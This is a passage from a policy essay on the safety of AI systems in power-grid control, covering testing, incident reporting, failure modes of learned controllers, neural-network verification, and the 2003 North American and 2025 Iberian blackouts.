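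The technical side looks manageable. Shanghai AI Lab ran its 18 models through 12 general benchmarks as well as the risk tests. For some of this work it used Inspect, a free tool from the British government's AI institute that supports tests in which a model operates external software. That software could be a grid simulator. The research system Grid-Agent, described earlier, already tests its fixes in an isolated environment.

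One of the laboratory's biology tests, which asks a model to troubleshoot a laboratory protocol and find the experimental errors, could also serve as a template. A grid test could ask a model to find a mistake in a switching plan. The developer would have to treat failure on this test as the warning, because the grid company is paying for a model that can find such mistakes. On the biology test, success is the warning because the same skill could help someone make a weapon.

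Existing scores can't replace a dedicated test. In Shanghai AI Lab's results, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 88.5 out of 100 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, but only 18.9 on GAIA, which sets multi-step tasks for AI assistants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.2 and 60.0 on the same tests. The gap illustrates why little can be inferred about a model's competence from how well it follows instructions, though these models are now well out of date and neither benchmark involves a power grid.

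Engineers' time would be the main expense. If an engineer needed ten minutes to check the right answer for each situation, 6,000 situations would take 1,000 hours, or about six months' work for one person. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but it would also need realistic network data, which grid companies have good security reasons to keep private. Arnold and Toner proposed a National AI Testbed, a digital platform where developers could stress-test their systems, run by the standards institute NIST. A body like NIST could hold the grid data and keep the test situations secret, so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

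A simulator can't measure what an operator does with bad advice. That takes a trial with real operators, in which the testers deliberately make some recommendations wrong. The evaluation of GridOptions in the Dutch control room involved real operators but included no poor proposals. A trial with only a handful of operators would give a rough estimate of how often people catch errors, far less precise than the results of 3,000 simulations.

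So the test is a feasible way to find bad models. It is much less able to prove that a good one is safe, because a simulator can omit the conditions that matter. A grid company would still want an independent check on the model's advice, whatever score the developer reported.

#### What happens when a model fails

Shanghai AI Lab sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow result calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a red result calls for suspending development or deployment. Suspension makes sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon. But stopping development of a model because it gives poor advice about substations would be unreasonable when most of its customers use it to write software or letters. For malfunctions, the penalty should apply only to the use in question, so the developer could not sell the model for live grid operation until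 it passes.

The developer would also have to repeat the test both before updates and between them, because a model can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the drift of process models over time among the significant risks of AI in operational technology. A grid that gains thousands of heat pumps in a year no longer matches the one in the simulator. An annual test with fresh data would catch some of this drift.

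Another objection is that greater capability may reduce the risk. Weapons skills become more dangerous as models improve, but mistakes should become rarer, so developers might solve this problem through their normal work of improving models. The objection is partly right, because frontier models have improved very quickly since Shanghai AI Lab ran its tests in 2025, and a newer model may well pass a test that an older one fails.

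But the number of accidents also depends on how many people use the model and how carefully they check it. Suppose 50 grid companies each ask for advice 200 times a year, which makes 10,000 requests. If one request in 1,000 produces a harmful recommendation, there are ten a year. If operators catch nine of them, one causes a blackout. Now suppose a new model makes harmful recommendations a tenth as often, and ten times as many companies use it. There are still ten harmful recommendations a year. If operators check less carefully because they have seen so few errors, and now catch only half, five cause blackouts.

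In this example, a model that is ten times better causes five times as many accidents. The result depends entirely on the invented growth in use and decline in checking. With the same 50 companies and equally careful operators, there would be one accident every ten years. Arnold and Toner give reasons to expect at least some decline in checking. In one of their scenarios, a ship's vision system works so well that captains sometimes stop posting a lookout, and one foggy night the system misses floating debris. In another, dispatchers see software sending ambulances to the wrong hospitals but assume its decisions are correct because its odd decisions had worked out before. Both scenarios are fictional, though Arnold and Toner note that researchers have documented this kind of misplaced trust many times.

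They also expect old models to stay in service long after better ones appear, just as airlines and stock exchanges still run programs in COBOL, a language from around 1960. A utility that has spent two years approving a model won't switch to a new one every few months.

If greater capability solves the problem, the sample entry will be a small burden, because good models will pass and developers will have evidence to show their customers.

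#### What the report would contain

After the cold evening, the developer's report would state which version of the model gave the advice, what readings it had received, what it recommended and whether the operator agreed. It would also state how many homes lost power and for how long, and name any other customers using the same version. Naming those customers would help other sectors learn of faults, which sector regulators can't easily arrange.

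Near misses are worth reporting because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. If an operator notices that the frequency is normal and rejects the model's advice, nobody loses power, but the model still made the error. Arnold and Toner wanted the government to collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, and suggested protecting confidential business information so that companies would be more willing to send them. The developer can report only what its customers tell it, so contracts would have to require customers to share this information.

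*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), another brief for CSET, sets out the standard contents of a mandatory report and recommends using them for voluntary reports and reports from the public too. With a common format, investigators could file the blackout as an unexplained failure on the first day and change the entry to an attack or a malfunction once they knew the cause.

Reports of real failures would also improve the test, because the engineers who write the simulated situations could add each reported failure to the next year's set. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* draws on hundreds of incidents in a public database and argues that preventing harm requires knowing how AI causes it in practice, not just in theory.

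### Defining the risk by its outcome

A legislature could instead stop listing causes and define a catastrophic risk by the harm alone, for example as more than 50 deaths in a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributed. The 60 deaths would then count whether the model had been hacked, had disobeyed or had misread the grid, and nobody would have to establish which of these had happened before deciding whether the law applied.

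This would also cover accidents that a category for infrastructure might miss. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, navigation apps send drivers into a wildfire because the roads in the evacuated district are empty. Lawyers could dispute whether a navigation app is part of critical infrastructure, but the number of deaths would be easier to establish.

Defining risks by outcome doesn't help a developer decide what to test. For example, the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample company policy published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A company following it would assess the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice and look for others itself. An engineer reading the policy would know to test for cyber offence, but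 would have to identify the risk of an infrastructure malfunction on a cold evening without its help.

The two remedies could work together, with the law defining the harm and a regulator publishing entries like the one above to show which tests it expected. Developers would probably resist the open-ended definition because it would make them answerable for causes nobody had listed. California's legislators have already dropped one such catch-all, which appeared in SB 1047.

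## How AI control systems fail without an attacker

Engineers have decades of practice at stopping faulty software from causing accidents, but people disagree about whether that practice is enough for learned systems. Dalrymple argues that it isn't, because testers can show how a model behaved in the conditions they tried but can't quantify how it will behave in all the others. A safety engineer might reply that nobody can test every state of a large conventional program either, and that the limiter described earlier works with both kinds of software.

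The reply is convincing for some failures and weak for others. Most of the experimental evidence comes from simulated power grids, where researchers can cause blackouts repeatedly.

### Conditions missing from the training data

When a storm brings down a transmission line, the power it carried takes other routes and the grid's voltages behave differently. If a model was trained on data from days when every line was working, its training data contains no examples of this behavior. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, an AI system in truly new conditions may fall back on a rigid routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

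*PFΔ* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) tested how well neural networks calculate power flow when grid equipment is missing. A power flow calculation works out the voltages and flows throughout a grid from what customers use and power stations produce. Operators repeat it thousands of times to see what would happen if a piece of equipment failed, so a faster method would be useful. The main tests used a standard model grid with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Neural networks trained only on the intact grid generally did badly once one or two lines or generators were missing. Adding cases with one missing component to the training data improved the results, even when two components were missing.

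A larger grid is a harder test. Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, trained three networks on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on an unfamiliar grid of 500. They measured the mismatch between power in and power out at each bus, which should be zero. In the most extreme case, the average error was 17 but the worst bus had an error of 775, so an engineer who saw only the average would have badly underestimated the problem. Training on all three small grids together didn't solve the problem. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training helped more, cutting one network's average error by 54.6% in the best case.

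The conventional method also struggles with difficult cases, but its failures are easier to notice because it gives no answer when it fails, whereas a neural network always gives one, even if it is inaccurate. Rivera and colleagues tested a standard solver, which starts from a guess and improves it until the power balances. They started it with every voltage set to the same value, and some of the test grids were close to collapse. It found a solution in 95.2% of cases on 57 buses, 65.7% on 118, 43.4% on 500 and none on 2,000. The solutions it found were almost exact.

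Ordinary safety practice can deal with this problem. The software can put the predicted voltages back into the grid's equations and check whether the power balances. If it doesn't, the software can discard the prediction and use the conventional solver instead. But no such equation exists for many of the jobs people want to give AI, such as deciding whether a jump in demand is the start of an emergency.

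### An objective that leaves out a physical limit

Suppose a waterworks trains a model to run its pumps as cheaply as possible while keeping a storage tank at least half full. Electricity prices change every 15 minutes, so the model learns to start and stop the pumps dozens of times a day. The tank never runs low and the bill falls. But each sudden stop sends a pressure wave down the water main, and after a few months the main bursts. The objective didn't include pressure, so more training on the same objective would not have prevented the burst.

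Grid researchers have a similar difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reinforcement-learning tasks created with grid operators in France, Britain and Germany. Its reward combines how long the grid keeps running, how much spare capacity its lines have, and what it costs to change the output of power stations. Rearranging the connections inside a substation is almost free. The simulator limits how often a controller can act on the same line, but Marchesini and colleagues note that people still debate how often operators can safely switch real equipment without wearing it out, so designers can't yet write an accurate limit into the objective.

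Including a known limit in a controller's training may not work either. Marchesini and colleagues also trained controllers with penalties for overloading lines or failing to meet demand. On the smallest grid, these controllers overloaded lines more severely than those trained without the penalties. The researchers suspect that the extra constraints made the task too hard to learn. Penalising a model for crossing a limit is therefore a poor substitute for equipment that enforces the limit.

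A reward that looks sensible can also make a controller much worse at its main job. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained a controller that plans several moves ahead to keep a grid of 14 substations running for 8,064 time steps. When they rewarded it only for keeping the grid running, it lasted 7,937 steps on average, or 98.4% of the total. With a reward that combined several aims, it averaged 4,484. They attribute the difference to noise in the more complicated reward, so this isn't a case of a missing limit.

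Even the good result includes some failures. The shortfall averaged only 127 steps, but its standard deviation across scenarios was 515, so the grid must have collapsed much earlier in some of them.

Controllers have performed much worse on larger grids. In the *RL2Grid* experiments, the best controller kept a grid of 14 substations running for 99% of a simulated month, but the best result was 29% on 36 substations and 28% on 118. Marchesini and colleagues limited each training run to 48 hours, so longer training might have helped. The 99% result also relied on a simple hand-written rule that stopped the controller from acting unless a line was above 95% of its capacity. Without the rule, the best algorithm reached only 74%. These controllers are far from ready for a national grid, which can have thousands of buses.

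### Bad readings

If a reservoir's level sensor sticks at 60% while the water continues to rise, a controller that relies on it keeps pumping until the reservoir overflows. Hand-written software would fail in the same way, and engineers have long used remedies such as a second sensor or an alarm when a reading hasn't changed for an hour.

Learned controllers can cope well with small random errors in their readings. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati et al., 2026) tested one on the layout of a real local grid in northern Germany, with simulated solar panels, car chargers and heat pumps. The controller could observe and adjust only a tenth of the connection points, but it reduced the total size of voltage and overload violations by 98.9%. Adding noise to the readings barely changed that figure. Inaccurate data about the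 lines reduced performance more, though the controller still dealt with most violations.

The noise in this experiment averaged out to zero, so it was a gentler test than a stuck sensor would be. Hoppe and colleagues also left out cases with extreme voltages because protection equipment would normally handle those. That is reasonable, but it means the results hold only where such equipment exists and works.

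Better information can help even a controller that does not learn. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026), a controller following a fixed rule kept a simulated grid running substantially longer when other software corrected its estimates of demand. Engineers can also look for weak points before an accident. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes tests in which a second program disturbs a grid controller's readings so that researchers can map where in the network errors do the most damage.

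### Models that change the system they learn from

The balancing model in the cold-evening blackout had to interpret a disturbance it had caused. That kind of feedback happens within seconds, but feedback can also develop over years through steps that each look successful.

Say a power company uses a model to predict which transformers will fail. In its first year, the model flags 100 transformers with an unusual temperature pattern, 80 of which would have failed. Crews replace all 100. The company then retrains the model on that year's records, which show 100 transformers with the pattern and no failures. The new model associates the pattern with healthy transformers and stops flagging it. The following year, transformers with the pattern are left in service and start to fail.

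The company could prevent this by recording which transformers it replaced and excluding them from the "no failure" examples. It could also inspect the transformers it removed to find out how many were faulty. Neither remedy is difficult, but someone has to realise that the records no longer show what would happen without the model.

### Controllers that work alone but not together

Three companies install batteries on the same rural power line, and each battery adjusts its output to keep the voltage steady. In this simplified example, each one corrects 80% of any error it measures. If the voltage is 10 volts too high, one battery acting alone lowers it by 8 volts, and its next correction leaves an error of 0.4 volts.

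When all three batteries respond at once to a voltage that is 10 volts too high, they lower it by 24 volts, leaving it 14 volts too low. They then raise it by 33.6 volts, leaving it 19.6 volts too high. The swings keep growing until protective equipment disconnects the line. None of the batteries is faulty, and each passed its own test. To find the problem, someone had to test them together, or at least know how many there were.

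### Operators and plausible advice

Operators are supposed to notice when a controller goes wrong, but a good controller gives them little practice. Suppose ten operators handle 200 overloaded lines a year, or 20 each. If the company installs a system that handles 99% of these events, only two a year remain. Each operator would then handle one every five years on average, and these are likely to be the hardest.

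Those operators will also be working under stress, which according to Sharma and Pursiainen narrows people's attention and makes them less tolerant of complexity. Constant alerts from the AI can add to the problem by delaying their response. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend investing substantially in simulator training and exercises. If each operator in the example handled 20 simulated overloads a year, they would get as much practice as before, but the company would save less labour than it had hoped.

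Over-trust is a particular danger with language models because their mistakes can be well written. A technician at a gas compressor station asks an assistant which valve to close before working on a pipe. The assistant recommends valve 14 and cites a section of the manual, but the right valve is 41 and the section doesn't exist. This answer looks just like a correct one, whereas a faulty sensor might produce an obviously absurd number.

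Thapa and colleagues warn of "shadow AI", where staff use unapproved AI tools for tasks such as troubleshooting. The company may then have no record of the advice those tools gave.

A company can catch some of these errors by making the assistant display the original manual page and having ordinary software check that the valve exists. These checks would expose an invented reference but not a citation of a real page about the wrong pipe, so the technician still needs to know the equipment.

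### What verification can prove

Neural-network verification calculates limits on a network's output for every input in a chosen range, including inputs that nobody tested. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) introduced exact worst-case guarantees for networks that solve a simplified, linear version of a grid-planning problem. The full equations for alternating current (AC) aren't linear, which makes the proofs much harder. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) reports that earlier researchers ran into computational difficulties with a grid of just 39 buses.

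In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) have since verified neural networks for grids of up to 793 buses. AC optimal power flow means finding the cheapest way to run the power stations while keeping every voltage, line and generator within its limits. They trained networks on 40,000 patterns of demand for each grid and tested them on 5,000 others. For one design, which predicts the voltage at every bus, the average violation of the voltage limits rounded to zero on all four grids. The worst violations were much larger, as the table shows. The table's figures are fractions of the normal voltage, so 0.10 means a voltage outside its limit by 10% of normal.

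| Buses | Worst violation in 5,000 tests, ordinary training | Proven upper limit, ordinary training | Proven upper limit, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The proven figures are upper limits, and some are very loose, so the 53.0 doesn't mean that the largest network would ever predict a voltage more than 50 times too high. Together, the 5,000 tests and the mathematical proof show only that the network's worst violation lies between 0.01 and 53.

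For the last column, Giraud and colleagues trained the networks to reduce the calculated worst case as well as the ordinary error. This lowered the limit for the largest grid to 0.35, which they say might still be too high for widespread use. But training took about 28 hours instead of 20, and the network's accuracy in meeting demand at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9%.

A few of the proofs ruled out one type of violation entirely. With worst-case training, the neural network for the 57-bus grid can't overload any line. Another design, which predicts only power station settings, can't set a generator's voltage outside its limits on the 118-bus grid.

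All these guarantees apply only to a fixed grid layout, with each customer's demand between 60% and 100% of its nominal level. On a record cold evening, demand might reach 105%, and the proof would no longer apply. A company could have the software switch to a conventional solver whenever demand left the proven range. It could also get stronger guarantees by choosing a narrower range. For the neural networks that set power stations' output, Giraud and colleagues found that nearly all the worst-case violations shrank almost to zero, but only as the range narrowed towards a single level of demand, which would make the model of little use to a grid company.

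Verification is also limited to the properties people choose to check. The waterworks in the earlier example could have proved that its tank would never run low, and the main would still have burst.

### Three gigawatts in 2.4 seconds

If nobody can prove that a model is safe in all conditions, a company might rely on an operator to overrule it. The physics of the grid determines how much time the operator has. Large generators on the same grid spin in step, at a speed that corresponds to a frequency of 50 hertz in Europe. When power stations produce more than customers use, the surplus makes the generators spin faster. The frequency initially rises at a rate of

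df/dt = f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the surplus power and S is the combined capacity of the generators. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that capacity.

Suppose a hypothetical grid running at 50 hertz has 30 gigawatts (GW) of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. An AI model wrongly disconnects 3 GW of demand, equal to 3 million homes using one kilowatt each. The frequency rises at 50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 30), or 0.625 hertz per second. If nothing responds, it reaches 51.5 hertz in 2.4 seconds. Power stations in continental Europe don't have to stay connected above that frequency, and if many disconnected together, the surplus of power could turn into a shortage.

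Calculating from the stored energy gives the same answer. The spinning machines hold 4 × 30, or 120, gigawatt-seconds. Their energy increases with the square of their speed, so spinning 3% faster requires about 6% more energy, or 7.2 gigawatt-seconds. A surplus of 3 gigawatts supplies that in 2.4 seconds.

On a real grid, power stations automatically reduce their output as the frequency rises, so the operator would probably have somewhat longer, but still far too little time to read an alarm, work out that the model was wrong and reconnect the customers. A right to override the model is almost useless against an error this fast, although people would still have to restore the power afterwards.

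If separate equipment prevents the model from disconnecting more than 300 megawatts (MW), the frequency rises at 0.0625 hertz per second and takes 24 seconds to pass 51.5 hertz. That is still very little time for a person to diagnose the problem. But the power stations have to cut their output by only 1% of their capacity to restore the balance, and automatic controls can do that. The cap protects the grid mainly by keeping the error small enough for those controls to correct.

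The cap has to cover the total disconnected over a period, because if it applied to each order separately, ten orders in quick succession would disconnect the full 3 GW. The company also has to review the cap as the grid changes. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronics and usually add no spinning mass. If they replaced enough generators to halve the inertia constant while the capacity S stayed the same, the 24 seconds would become 12.

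A cap that protects the grid may do little to protect customers. The model can still cut off 300,000 homes, and the mistaken disconnection of 200 MW on the cold evening would have been within the cap. To protect those homes, the company would need a lower cap or an independent check that an emergency was real. A lower cap would also limit the model's response to real emergencies, so conventional relays would have to handle the larger ones.

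Human override is much more useful against slow failures. The waterworks had months to notice how often its pumps were starting, and the power company had a year to question why its model had stopped flagging transformers.

### What is different about learned systems

Conventional software can fail in most of these ways. Programmers overlook unusual conditions and forget physical limits, hand-written controllers act on readings from broken sensors and counteract each other, and people can become too dependent on any reliable machine. Engineers already have remedies for all these failures, and many also work on learned systems. For example, a pressure-relief valve on the water main would have prevented the burst whether the pumping schedule came from a programmer or a model.

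Several of these failures are harder to find in advance when the controller is learned. An engineer can add up the 80% settings on the three batteries and find the problem on paper, but a learned controller may have no such fixed setting. It might correct 30% of an error on a normal day and 120% on an unusual one, and an update from the supplier could change both figures. It is also hard to tell how heavily a neural network relies on each sensor, whereas engineers can trace which sensors a hand-written program uses.

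A forgotten limit is also more dangerous when a system learns by trial and error. A programmer who forgets about pressure waves might still write a gentle pumping schedule by luck or habit, but a model rewarded for cheap pumping will tend to find the harsh schedule because it is the cheapest.

Two of the failures have no close equivalent in conventional software. The transformer model got worse when the company retrained it, because its own success had distorted the records. A fixed program doesn't degrade this way. In the other failure, the system gave a wrong valve number and generated a nonexistent section of the manual to support it. An ordinary database can contain a wrong valve number, but it doesn't generate a false source for it.

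Repairing an AI model also takes more testing than repairing conventional software. After correcting one line of a conventional program, engineers can test only the parts that depend on it. Retraining a model after an accident may also change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the accident, so the company has to repeat all its tests, including the ones the old model passed.

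## Whether such a failure could become a catastrophe

The wrongful disconnection on the cold evening would harm one city for a night, but it would not be a catastrophe. An outage costs customers far more than the price of the electricity they don't receive, because missing a few dollars' worth of power can make a factory lose a day's output or spoil a shop's frozen food. Suppose the harm is $10,000 for each missing megawatt-hour. Losing 200 megawatts for ten hours (2,000 megawatt-hours) would then cost $20 million, and losing 10 gigawatts for the same time (100,000 megawatt-hours) would cost $1 billion.

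The mistake would therefore have to be 50 times larger to reach the dollar threshold in California's law. Even then it might not meet the law's test, which covers property but probably not lost output. Insurers also separate the two. SecurityWeek describes a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London in which an attack blacks out most of the American East Coast. Its list of likely claims puts spoiled goods in cold storage under property damage and lists business interruption separately.

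### How one error becomes many

An error can grow by cascading. Suppose four transmission lines carry 1,000 megawatts into a city, 250 on each, and each line can carry up to 320. If a falling tree disables one line, the other three have to carry about 333 megawatts each. That exceeds their limit, so their protection disconnects them too, and the city loses power.

If each line could have carried 340 megawatts, the city would have kept its power. Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single piece of equipment. The rule doesn't cover two losses at once. With two lines gone, the remaining two would have to carry 500 megawatts each.

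An AI system could start a cascade by disconnecting a line that the grid needs, or extend one by giving operators bad advice. Cascades can also spread beyond the grid. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and communications as hubs through which problems in one kind of infrastructure escalate into others. In a blackout, mobile phone masts stop working once their batteries run down, and repair crews may need those masts to coordinate.

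The other way is common-mode failure, in which a shared flaw makes several systems fail together even if no failure spreads from one company to the next. Suppose three grid operators each have a 0.01 probability of a serious AI failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000001, an average of once in a million years.

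Now suppose the three operators rent the same model, and a tenth of their failures come from a shared cause, such as a bad update. If each operator has a 0.01 chance of failing in a given year, the shared cause makes all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or about once in a thousand years. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Here a beta of only 10% makes the joint failure a thousand times more likely than if the operators failed independently.

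The difference is even larger if the failures have to happen on the same day. Three independent failures would all fall on one day about once in 133 billion years, whereas a bad update can reach every customer in an afternoon. Adding operators doesn't help much either, because if 30 companies rent the model and the shared fault affects all of them, they still fail together once in a thousand years.

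Nobody seems to have measured the beta factor for AI in infrastructure, so the 10% is only an assumption. The calculation also assumes, pessimistically, that a shared fault hits every company. Companies have different networks and settings, and a model that misreads cold evenings will do no harm where evenings are warm.

Renting the shared model can still be sensible for each company. Suppose it fails only half as often as the models the three companies would build for themselves, but every failure affects all three. Together they would have 0.015 company failures a year instead of 0.03, but once in 200 years all three would fail at the same time. Each company gets a more reliable product and has little reason to consider the harm from everyone failing at once. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the more general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that dependence on shared models could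 make failures correlated instead of isolated. They add that the start of a failure, its spread and the loss of any way to recover each need separate evidence.

The two mechanisms can also combine. A shared fault that takes several pieces of equipment out of service at once exceeds what the N-1 rule covers and can start a cascade.

### Ohio in 2003

The two large blackouts below give an idea of how far a grid failure can spread and how long the damage lasts, though neither involved AI. At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, a hidden timing error stopped the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The operators didn't know the software had stopped, and took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

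Less than an hour later, at 15:05, a high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected. Two other important lines had disconnected by 15:42. People outside the control room phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators didn't understand what was happening. After another major line disconnected at 16:05:57, the failure began to spread faster than people could respond. By 16:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into several electrical islands.

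The alarm fault, which damaged no equipment, deprived the operators of the hour in which they could have acted, for example by deliberately disconnecting some customers around Cleveland. A machine-learning monitoring system could do the same harm by classifying an unfamiliar pattern as normal. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which investigated for both governments, listed inadequate awareness of the situation as one of four groups of causes, along with poor understanding of the system, poor tree trimming, and weak diagnostic support from the regional coordinators.

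The blackout stopped spreading partly because electrical disturbances weaken with distance, and strong, densely connected lines absorbed the remainder. Disconnections at the edges also separated healthy areas from the collapsing one. Some islands, or sections cut off from the rest of the grid, kept their power because they could generate enough for their remaining customers after automatic equipment disconnected the others.

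### Spain and Portugal in 2025

People had much less time in the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate it. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on their findings, describes the blackout as a cascade driven by excessive voltage, the first of its kind in Europe.

Voltage is roughly the pressure that pushes current through a line. Generators can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's flow that does no useful work but affects the voltage. If the voltage rises too far, a generator's protection system disconnects it to prevent damage. The generator then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next generator disconnects.

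At 12:32:57, the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and one second after that another 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the blackout was complete at 12:33:29.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 happened so quickly that the high voltage didn't officially count as a voltage violation. A chapter of the experts' report, reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), records that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. To count as a violation under the European classification, it would have had to stay that high for more than 30 seconds.

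The grid had satisfied the N-1 rule all morning, according to Digital Substation, but this gave little protection because so many generators reacted to the same voltage. Solar installations below one megawatt disconnected in large numbers, and local network operators couldn't see their output in real time. Many larger renewable plants ran in a fixed mode that didn't adjust to voltage. A significant number of generators also had noncompliant protection settings, and some disconnected when they should have stayed on. The shared reaction to voltage was a common-mode failure within a cascade, and thousands of home batteries using the same learned controller could react together in a similar way.

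The emergency defences in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of power rather than excessive voltage. They automatically disconnected customers, which lightens the load on the lines and tends to push voltage up. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that such schemes can make excessive voltage worse. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review by EPRI, an American research institute. Both companies own power stations, so they have an interest in how people explain the blackout.

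The collapse largely stopped at the French border, with only a small area of south-western France affected briefly. Once the lines to France had disconnected, the Iberian grid lost support from the rest of Europe but could no longer spread the failure there. Portugal lost power completely although, as its energy minister pointed out in a statement (Government of Portugal, 2026), all the technical causes lay outside the country.

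The table compares the scale of the two blackouts. The 2003 figures come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) and from the documentary makers Retro Report. The lost demand and restoration times for 2025 come from Digital Substation.

| | North America, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 50 million | Roughly 55 million live in the area |
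| Demand lost | 61,800 megawatts | 31,538 megawatts |
| Duration | 29 hours in most major cities, and up to four days in parts of the United States | 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |
| Deaths | At least 11 | No figure in ENTSO-E's summary |
| Cost | $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States | About $2.4 billion on the rough calculation below |
| What stopped the spread | Distance, strong lines, and islands with enough generation | Disconnection from France |

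The Iberian cost is calculated as if power returned at a steady rate, so that customers missed half the electricity they would have used during the restoration. That gives about 240,000 megawatt-hours, or $2.4 billion at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. The same price fits the 2003 blackout reasonably well. Retro Report puts the loss at $6 billion, which is what losing 61,800 megawatts for about ten hours would cost. Ten hours is plausible because many customers had power back well before the 29 hours were up.

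So an ordinary technical failure can do billions of dollars of damage without an attacker. ENTSO-E's official summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, lists no AI system among the causes. In one respect Spain had too little automation, because its operators switched shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Simple automatic switches could have helped without any AI. AI may help in other ways, and CSIS's *AI for the Grid* argues that it can improve forecasts and speed up restoration. A fair estimate of the danger must subtract the blackouts that better tools would prevent.

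### Whether careful organisations can prevent such accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have accidents however carefully they are run. Such systems combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows quickly from another, leaving little time to intervene. No single failure explains the resulting accidents, which Perrow called normal because they come from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

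He thinks adding safety equipment is only a partial remedy, because every device is another part that can interact with the rest. It is also hard to organise a control room for a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires immediate obedience to a central plan.

In 1984 Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly predictable. AI could make them less predictable. One company's model may respond to readings that another company's model has just changed, and neither company would know how the other's model works. Sharma and Pursiainen apply Perrow's idea to infrastructure run partly by AI, and expect small disruptions to spread through the links between such systems and become large outages. They base this on earlier safety research and have no count of such outages.

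The main reply to Perrow's theory came from researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied organisations that would be dangerous according to the theory but rarely had serious accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. Their staff look hard for small errors and can report their own without punishment. Crews train constantly, and in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. On a carrier, a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop flights.

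The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of dangerous near misses, some involving the safety systems themselves, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. The arsenal had looked like a good case for high reliability theory because it had never had an accidental detonation.

Both blackouts support the reply more than Perrow, at least on the question of preventability. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the 2003 blackout was preventable, and trimming trees is not a complex problem. In Spain, an audit could have found the faulty protection settings. EPRI notes that excessive voltage had repeatedly disconnected generators and customers there before 2025. A high-reliability organisation would have treated those episodes as warnings.

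Perrow better explains what happened once the Iberian collapse began. Equipment meant to protect individual generators helped to bring down the grid, and a defence designed for one emergency was useless or harmful in another. Euronews (2026) quotes the president of ENTSO-E calling the collapse "a perfect storm of multiple factors".

A high-reliability culture probably wouldn't transfer easily to AI either. An aircraft carrier's crew practises by launching and landing aircraft every day, but operators with a good AI controller get little practice. They also can't easily search a rented model for small errors. Good organisations could probably make AI-caused blackouts rare, but a grid still needs ways to contain one, such as lines that disconnect at a border and controls that work without the model.

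### What $100 billion of damage would take

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is twice as many people as the 2003 blackout affected, for several times as long. GovAI estimates that the disruption would be about 10,000 times greater than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

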